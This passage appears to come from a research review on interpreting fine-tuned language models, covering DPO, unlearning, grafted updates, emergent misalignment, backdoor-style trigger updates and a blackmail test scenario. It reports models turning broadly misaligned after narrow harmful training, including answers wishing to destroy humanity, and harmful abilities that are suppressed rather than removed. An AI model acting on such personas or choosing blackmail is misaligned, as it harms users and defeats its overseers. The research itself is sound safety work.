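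*Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) found variation of this kind. The study trained models in 25 data settings, with three seeds each, and used interventions to score which of two ways of resolving a conflict each model relied on. On average, the score rose with the redundancy of the training documents up to the second-highest level. But in 13 of the 25 settings the three seeds' scores differed by more than 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and in eight they indicated different mechanisms. The experiment supports a claim about the average effect of redundancy, but someone with only one model per setting would have misidentified the typical mechanism in many settings.

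Seeds also matter for claims about where a mechanism is. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token developed similarly across seeds of the same Pythia model, but their positions varied considerably. A feature can likewise end up in a different neuron in each run. Positions may vary less across fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model, but that needs testing.

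The choice of control data determines what a comparison can show. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* further trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen base model on ordinary text mixed with invented documents about an AI system that cares about animal welfare. The control run replaced each invented document with ordinary text of the same length. Both models then went through the same post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. On a 0 to 100 scale of how strongly a model shows the behaviour, the model trained on the invented documents scored 46 and the control scored 29. The control rules out the extra training alone as the explanation, but the invented documents also differed from ordinary text in style and format, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of their message.

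### Moving an update to another checkpoint

The main experiments in the same study test how much an update depends on the weights around it. The researchers fitted an update Δ to the base model, then added it to the post-trained version:

θ = θ_post + αΔ

The strength α is normally 1. The study calls this grafting. It differs from retention because it combines the update with weights that the update was not trained with. For comparison, the researchers trained other updates directly on the post-trained models, using the same documents. The table gives averages over four behaviours, on scales from 0 to 100. Belief is the probability a model assigns to the documents' invented entities being real.

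| Model and measure | Before training | Update trained on the post-trained model | Update moved from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, belief | 25.1 | 95.1 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, behaviour | 24.5 | 60.9 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, belief | 38.5 | 94.8 | 97.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, behaviour | 27.2 | 74.6 | 42.5 |

The moved updates transferred the beliefs in full. They produced 80 per cent of the behavioural gain from direct training in Qwen, but 32 per cent in Llama. Installing these beliefs evidently doesn't require fitting the update to the post-trained weights, but getting the model to act on them depends more on those weights.

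The comparison does not measure this dependence exactly, because the two columns contain different updates. Δ may encode something different because it was fitted to the base model, or it may work less well with the post-trained weights. Measuring the dependence directly would require scoring the same update in both models and calculating its interaction with post-training, as for the two parts of an update.

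Training on conversations gave a more extreme result. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen on bad medical advice, which can make a model give harmful answers even to unrelated questions. Training the post-trained model directly produced such answers 15.0 per cent of the time. The update from the base model produced them only 0.13 per cent of the time at normal strength, but 15.8 per cent at triple strength. These are averages over three seeds, and the gap is far too large to come from picking the best strength. A test at normal strength alone would have wrongly suggested that the update contained almost nothing relevant to the behaviour.

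The checkpoint at which training starts also affects the side effects. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the researchers fitted updates for the animal-welfare behaviour at different stages and added each one to the final instruction-trained model. They then measured how decisively the model preferred some items over others. The score was 61.3 without an update, between 31.9 and 44.2 with updates fitted after instruction training had begun, and 63.4 with the one fitted before it. The earlier update also produced less of the intended behaviour, 42.4 compared with 57.0 for an update fitted to the final model. Because the same documents can have quite different effects at different checkpoints, a claim about the data's effects has to name the checkpoint.

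Adding a weight update at the end of training can also overstate the effect the data would have earlier in training. In the animal-welfare experiment with control documents, the researchers took the difference between the two models' weights just before post-training and added it to the finished control model. The resulting model scored 72 for the behaviour, compared with 46 for the model trained on the documents before post-training.

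They found a larger gap in a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model that other researchers had trained on documents about good values. After instruction training, this model chose blackmail in 31.5 per cent of runs of a test scenario, compared with 37 per cent for a control model. When they took the weight difference from before instruction training and added it to the finished control model, the rate fell to 1.2 per cent. Because this update was added after instruction training, that training could not weaken it. Measuring the documents' effect after post-training still requires running the post-training.

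## What the evidence supports about fine-tuned models

Developers who fine-tune a model usually want to know something broader than the effect of one head or matrix, such as whether training removed a harmful behaviour, taught the model something new or changed it in unintended ways. The experiments often support only a narrower answer.

### Removed or only suppressed

A model that has stopped producing insults may have lost the weights that produced them, or may still have those weights but no longer activate them. The two cases look the same on ordinary prompts, but a suppressed behaviour can return after further training or on an unusual prompt.

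Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for this difference in GPT-2 Medium. They made the model less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of continuations, one preferred (y⁺) and one rejected (y⁻). DPO minimises

−log σ( β log [p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)] − β log [p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)] )

where p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ the probability under the original model, σ the logistic function and β a constant. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred continuation more strongly than the original did.

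The output of an MLP block is a sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, in which each neuron multiplies a fixed vector v by its activation m. Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments, then looked for neurons whose vectors point in the same direction as the probe. DPO lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but hardly changed these vectors. Throughout the network, the parameters before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons activated less because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the residual stream away from the states that trigger them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capability rather than removing it. They supported this by showing that a small edit to the trained weights restored toxicity to its original level.

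The return of toxicity is good evidence that the trained model still contained weights able to produce toxic text, but it doesn't establish that DPO reduced toxicity by lowering the activations of toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation directly in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. They set chosen neurons in each original model to their average activations after DPO, then measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

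| Model | Toxicity before and after DPO | Reproduced by the 256 most toxic neurons | Reproduced by just over half of all MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 → 0.210 | 23.9% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 → 0.241 | 3.1% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 → 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 → 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The last column covers every neuron whose change during DPO reduced its output along the toxicity direction. Yang and colleagues sort these neurons into four groups by whether a neuron's vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative. The groups needn't be four separate mechanisms. The patch also leaves out every neuron whose change increased its output along the toxicity direction, which explains how it could outdo DPO itself. Still, the table is strong evidence against the idea that DPO works mainly by suppressing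 a few toxic neurons. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* reached a similar conclusion by ablating the most toxic neurons, which accounted for 31.8 per cent of the reduction.

Both sets of results can be right. Suppose a model swears whenever the total toxic signal from its neurons exceeds 1. Before training the total is 1.5, and the most toxic neurons supply 0.1 of it. Silencing them leaves 1.4, so the model still swears. DPO slightly reduces the signal from thousands of neurons, which brings the total down to 0.9. A small increase can then bring the swearing back, and the most toxic neurons could supply it. In these models, preference training suppressed toxicity through small changes spread over many neurons, and at least in GPT-2 Medium, it left weights that could still produce toxic text.

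Alignment training may reorganise the weights behind harmful answers as well as suppress those answers. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) measured how sharply pruning weights reduces harmful answers compared with useful abilities. Across several model families, harmful responses were easier to separate from useful abilities in models with alignment training than in their pretrained counterparts. The study acknowledges that this comparison does not fully isolate the effect of alignment, because the aligned models had also had more training of other kinds.

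#### Unlearning

The same question arises with machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget chosen data without retraining it from scratch. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers and, in most cases, restored much of the supposedly forgotten information. The methods had changed the final decision but preserved the relevant features in earlier layers. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes one way this can happen in language models, where some neurons learn to keep the model from showing knowledge that it still contains.

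Forgotten material can also come back without anyone trying to recover it. *CATA* (2026) reports that a model partly recovered image classes it had unlearned after it went on to unlearn others. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that language models tend to recover forgotten text after further training on harmless data that doesn't contain it.

When an unlearned model recovers forgotten facts after further training, researchers need a control, because the model may have learned the facts again from that training. The usual control is a model retrained from the start without the unwanted data. Suppose the unlearned model correctly answers 5 per cent of questions about the forgotten facts, and 60 per cent after further training. If the retrained model also climbs from 5 to 60 per cent under the same training, that training is enough to explain the recovery. If it stays at 5 per cent,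 the unlearned model must have kept something from the unwanted data.

Even a well-controlled result may not extend to other models or other facts. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) applied the same unlearning procedure to versions of Llama-3.2-3B that had learned the same things in six different orders. In four versions, only the targeted wording became less likely, while in the other two, an alternative wording with the same meaning did too. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) found that knowledge from fine-tuning disappears much faster than knowledge from pretraining, so success on facts that researchers planted for a test is weak evidence of success on facts learned in pretraining. A model that relearns no faster than one that never saw the data has probably lost that knowledge, as far as that kind of training can reveal, but low scores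 immediately after unlearning support only the claim that the model no longer displays it.

### New abilities and exposed ones

Researchers also use fine-tuning to find out what a model already knows. But if a little training makes a model good at a task, the training may have created the ability rather than exposed an existing one.

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained only to predict the next state of a physical system. To test whether a network represented a quantity such as energy or gravitational force, they fitted a linear probe to its activations without changing its weights. They compared this with fine-tuning the entire network to output the quantity. Both tests used systems with conditions outside the training range.

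| System and quantity | Linear probe on the frozen network: error, correlation | Full fine-tuning: error, correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Supernova, internal energy | 140%, 0.21 | 18%, 0.71 |
| Orbits, gravitational force | 24.5%, 0.91 | 81.5%, 0.05 |

In the supernova, the frozen networks predicted the gas poorly, and a probe found almost no usable information about its internal energy in their activations. After fine-tuning, the answers were still fairly accurate. The network could have learned during fine-tuning to calculate internal energy from pressure and temperature, which are among its inputs. A researcher who saw only the fine-tuned result would have credited the original network with knowledge that the probe couldn't find in it.

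The orbit example shows the opposite error. A transformer with 109 million parameters represented the force well before fine-tuning. A probe on its raw inputs reached a correlation of only 0.45, so the network had computed something useful. But the fine-tuning data contained stars of just one mass. Among the neurons that changed most, the correlation with speed and radius fell by about 0.15, while information about mass survived. The fine-tuned network then failed on unfamiliar systems, which would have wrongly suggested that the original had never represented the force.

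Fine-tuning doesn't always distort the answer this much. In a simulation of turbulent gas, the probe's error was 36.9 per cent and the fine-tuned network's was 41.2 per cent. For a red supergiant star, the errors were 18.2 and 21.1 per cent. A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the quantity. Internò and colleagues also chose the layer for the orbital probe using the same 50 test sets on which they report its performance. This somewhat inflates the probe's score, but is unlikely to explain a gap between 0.91 and 0.05.

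A better way to test whether fine-tuning exposed an existing ability is to give the same fine-tuning to a network that lacks it, such as one with random weights or one whose pretraining left out the relevant material. If that network learns just as quickly, the original had no head start. Evidence from before fine-tuning is stronger still. In the entity-tracking experiments, for example, Prakash and colleagues found the circuit in the base model. Success after fine-tuning, on its own, shows only what a model can learn from its starting weights, and a model that fails may still have had the ability beforehand.

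### A small update and a broad change

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) summarise the original result in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. After GPT-4o learned to write code with undisclosed security flaws, roughly 20 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, with some expressing misogyny or a wish to destroy humanity. A single small change to the model might explain all of this behaviour.

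Experiments in 2025 made that idea plausible. Researchers produced emergent misalignment with LoRA adapters of rank one, the lowest possible rank. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) tests how robust the phenomenon is, using the same kind of adapter with a scaling factor of 256 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Drake and Eberstadt describe another 2025 study, in which researchers took a direction in the activations of a rank-one model and added it to the original model. They also removed it from the rank-one model and two others with the same parent. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, note that such interventions suppressed misalignment across separately trained models.

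A low-rank update can still be large, because rank is the number of independent directions in the update, not its size. With a scaling factor of 256, small changes to the two thin matrices can produce a large change in the model's weights. Even if a rank-one update causes misalignment, an unrestricted update may not cause it in the same way.

#### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir asked whether models fine-tuned on different harmful data also use the same components. They fine-tuned three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with rank-32 adapters, one each on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. For each fine-tuned model, they estimated a direction that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and ranked 368 heads by how far this moved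 the activations along that direction.

The same three heads appeared in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen by chance. The agreement is a little less surprising because the medical model had generated all the answers used to estimate the directions. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of the top five heads in each fine-tuned model with the outputs of the same heads in the original model.

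| Training data | Misaligned answers, unchanged model | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers, and the chosen heads beat all ten random sets in every model. The replacement didn't make the answers less coherent. These heads therefore account for a good part of the misalignment, at least on the nine prompts that Haseeb and Tahir used. Their signals are also partly interchangeable between models. Inserting the three shared heads' outputs from one model into another restored, on average, 59 to 119 per cent of their effect on the model's preference for prewritten misaligned answers.

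The misalignment may still not come from the updates to these heads, because the adapters also changed the MLP blocks, which Haseeb and Tahir did not search. Reverting only the weights of the five heads would show how much of the effect comes from their updates.

#### From adapters to full fine-tuning

Drake and Eberstadt worked with Qwen2.5 models of up to 32 billion parameters and compared LoRA with full fine-tuning. They also tested a direction associated with a misaligned persona. Each figure is the percentage of all answers that a judge model rated both coherent and misaligned.

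| Experiment | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Train on insecure code with LoRA | 3.4% | 0.3% with full fine-tuning |
| Add the direction to a model that shares only its pretraining with the source | 2.83% | About 1.1% with random directions |
| Remove the direction from a model with openly harmful training | 10% | 21% before removal |
| Steer away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 32 billion parameters | About 28% | About 19% without steering |
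| The same with 7 billion parameters | About 50% | About 24% without steering |

Adding the direction causes some misalignment, and removing it leaves about half, so the direction contributes to misalignment but doesn't fully explain it. The last two rows show that steering away from the direction during training increased misalignment, while steering along random directions of matching size left misalignment at or below the normal level. If bad medical advice could cause misalignment only through this direction, steering away from it should have reduced misalignment, so the advice can evidently cause misalignment in another way too.

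The first row shows that results from adapters don't always carry over to full fine-tuning. Both models started from the same weights and were trained on the same insecure code, but full fine-tuning taught the model to write insecure code without making its other answers noticeably worse. It also moved the activations away from the persona direction, while LoRA moved them towards it. Full fine-tuning on openly harmful medical advice did cause broad misalignment. The two methods used different learning rates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of trainable parameters.

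In the tested Qwen models, a low-rank update can be enough to cause broad misalignment, and a few heads or one direction can account for part of it. Whether full fine-tuning has the same effect in these models depends on the training data.

### Reinforcement learning and silent reasoning in chess

Some language models do part of their reasoning without writing words. They feed their last hidden state back in as the next input, and researchers call each of these vectors a latent thought. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to use four latent thoughts before writing its analysis of a chess position. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of legal moves rose from 48 to 61 per cent on 100 test positions, and false announcements of checkmate fell from 19 to none.

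Kshirsagar concludes that much of the improvement from reinforcement learning is in the weights. In one sense this must be true, because the models before and after training receive the same prompts and differ only in their weights. But the new weights may help by producing better thoughts, so Kshirsagar tested this by replacing the thoughts in both models.

| What fills the thought positions | Legal moves before → after reinforcement learning | False checkmates before → after |
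|---|---|---|
| The model's own thoughts | 48% → 58% | 19 → 0 |
| One average vector for every board | 48% → 58% | 20 → 0 |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 48% → 60% | 17 → 0 |
| Nothing, with the positions removed | 44% → 57% | 22 → 0 |
| Padding tokens | 39% → 53% | 18 → 0 |
| Zeros | 1% → 9% | 0 → 0 |

The top row has 58 per cent instead of 61 because repeated runs of the same model vary slightly. The difference between the two models is 10 points with their own thoughts and 13 points with no thoughts, so the improvement does not depend on what the thoughts contain. The thoughts contained little about the board, since the vectors for different positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, both before and after reinforcement learning.

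Kshirsagar also argues, on weaker evidence, that reinforcement learning made the model more robust to disrupted thoughts. With zeros in place of the thoughts, the later model kept 16 per cent of its legal moves and the earlier one kept 2 per cent. But the later model started with legal moves in more positions, and it lost them in 49, compared with 47 for the earlier model. Kshirsagar reports both calculations and prefers the proportional one.

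The gain in legal moves is uncertain, because a rate of 48 per cent on 100 positions has a standard error of 5 points. On 1,000 positions the later model scored 56.7 per cent, but Kshirsagar did not repeat the larger test on the earlier model. The drop in false claims of checkmate is much clearer, since the later model made only 5 in the larger test. The model did not get better at choosing strong moves. It matched a chess engine's first choice 9 or 10 per cent of the time throughout, about as often as a random legal move would. All these results come from one training run per model.

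#### Where the weights changed

Kshirsagar also measured the update by subtracting the earlier weights from the later ones, and found 86.2 per cent of the total squared change in the MLP matrices. This is weak evidence of localisation, because those matrices hold about 81 per cent of the weights in this model's attention and MLP blocks, so an evenly spread change would give nearly the same figure. The gating matrices, which control how strongly each MLP neuron responds, hold about 27 per cent of the weights but account for 56.5 per cent of the change. Within an average matrix, the change was concentrated in about 2.5 directions out of a possible 32.

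None of this is a causal test. Kshirsagar proposes the right experiment as future work, which is to add the main directions of change to the earlier model and see whether legal moves increase, or remove them from the later model and see whether legal moves decline. Random directions with the same total size would be a suitable control. Measuring an update from 150 steps with shuffled rewards would also help, because any short training run might produce a change with few directions.

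Reinforcement learning changed this model's weights so that it almost stopped announcing false checkmates, regardless of what filled the thought positions. No experiment has yet shown which weight changes caused this.

### Activation similarity and verbal descriptions

Two other kinds of evidence about fine-tuned models are easier to collect than a reversion or a patch, but they are better for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

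#### Similarity between activations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the similarity matrices of two models' activations at a given layer, and identical matrices score 1. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) used CKA to compare a half-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after fine-tuning on bad medical advice. The early layers stayed much the same, but the last three differed, with the largest difference in the third from last. This pattern was almost identical across three training seeds.

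A low score shows that the activations differ, but the difference may have nothing to do with the behaviour, and a small change that strongly affects the behaviour may barely affect the score. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore patched activations from the original model into the third-to-last layer of the fine-tuned one. On prompts about urgent symptoms, the share of answers that recommended immediate care rose by 11.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.2 to 20.4. Patching the third layer had no significant effect.

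This confirms that the activations at the late layer carry part of the change. But patching a whole layer also carries over the effects of changes in earlier layers, so patching a late layer should work better than patching the third, regardless of where fine-tuning made the decisive change. Comparing neighbouring layers and reverting their weights would narrow down the location. Without such tests, low similarity at a layer supports the claim that two models process these inputs differently there, but it doesn't support a causal claim.

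#### Models that describe their own updates

Another approach is to ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned. Diff interpretation tuning, a method from 2025, trains a LoRA adapter for this purpose. The training set contained thousands of updates, each of which made a model favor some topic only after a secret trigger phrase. A single adapter, trained to make the model name the topic when combined with any of these updates, also worked well on updates outside the training set.

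However, the adapter failed to identify the trigger phrases, and adapters trained on hidden topics performed poorly at summarising news stories that other updates had taught the model. The model's answers are not guaranteed to be true, and fluent wrong answers are hard to distinguish from correct ones.

In the successful tests, the question and the adapter stay the same while the answer changes with the update. The update must therefore contain information about the topic that the adapter can make readable. Like a successful probe, this result does not show how the update produces the behaviour. The model that gives the description also differs slightly from the model being described, because it includes the adapter's weights.

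Researchers can test the description as a prediction by removing the adapter and checking whether the fine-tuned model behaves as described. They can then ask the same question about updates from neutral training data to see how often the adapter describes behaviour that isn't there. A correct description supports a claim about what the model learned from the update, but it does not establish the mechanism. To connect the description with particular weights, researchers would need to revert parts of the update and see which reversions remove the behaviour.

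### Proposed standards for explaining a change in behaviour

Ciaperoni and colleagues argue that an explanation of a fine-tuned model should be about the change itself. If B is a measure of behaviour, such as the percentage of answers that recommend urgent care, the thing to explain is

ΔB = B(model after training) − B(model before training)

whenever its size exceeds a threshold chosen for the application. Explaining the later model alone can't achieve this, because whatever an analysis finds there may have existed before. Part of their motivation is legal. They cite the EU's AI Act and American and Chinese rules under which companies may have to document what a substantial modification did. They propose ten requirements:

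| Requirement | What it asks researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Aligned measurement | Test both models on the same inputs and the same scale |
| Localisation | Name the layers, heads or circuits involved |
| Contrastive relevance | Pick out differences that accompany the change in behaviour |
| Robustness | Check that the explanation survives reworded prompts and small changes to the models |
| Specificity | Use a placebo to rule out general effects of training |
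| Causal verifiability | Make predictions that an intervention could refute |
| Operability | Identify something that developers can change without much harm elsewhere |
| Onset localisation | Use intermediate checkpoints to find when the change began |
| Traceability | Link every claim to its data, prompts and settings |
| Clear and calibrated claims | Separate correlations from the results of interventions |

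The placebo is the most useful addition to ordinary practice. In the worked example, the original model recommended urgent care in 29.0 per cent of answers to 93 prompts, and fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered this by more than the 10-point threshold. For the placebo, a model fine-tuned with the same set-up on correct medical advice, the 95 per cent interval for the change ran from −4.3 to 18.3 points. This interval allows for an improvement but rules out a large fall, so the bad advice caused the decline, not medical fine-tuning in general. In a similar control by Haseeb and Tahir, replacing the medical model's five heads in a model trained on good medical advice hardly changed that model's preference for misaligned answers.

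The requirement for causal verifiability is too loose to settle most of the disputes described here. A patch at a late layer satisfies it, though it cannot identify the responsible weights. The list omits separate tests of necessity and sufficiency, a check that a claim about particular weights still holds after reparameterisation, and a requirement to rule out rival mechanisms that would pass the same intervention test. Those additions would matter most for the localisation requirement, where a stable result is easy to mistake for a causal one.

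Outside auditors who can only send prompts to a model also can't meet some of the requirements. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that they can still compare two versions of a model on matched prompts and check whether the results are stable. These auditors can't patch activations or revert weights, and they can run the placebo comparison only if the company trains a placebo model and gives them access to it.
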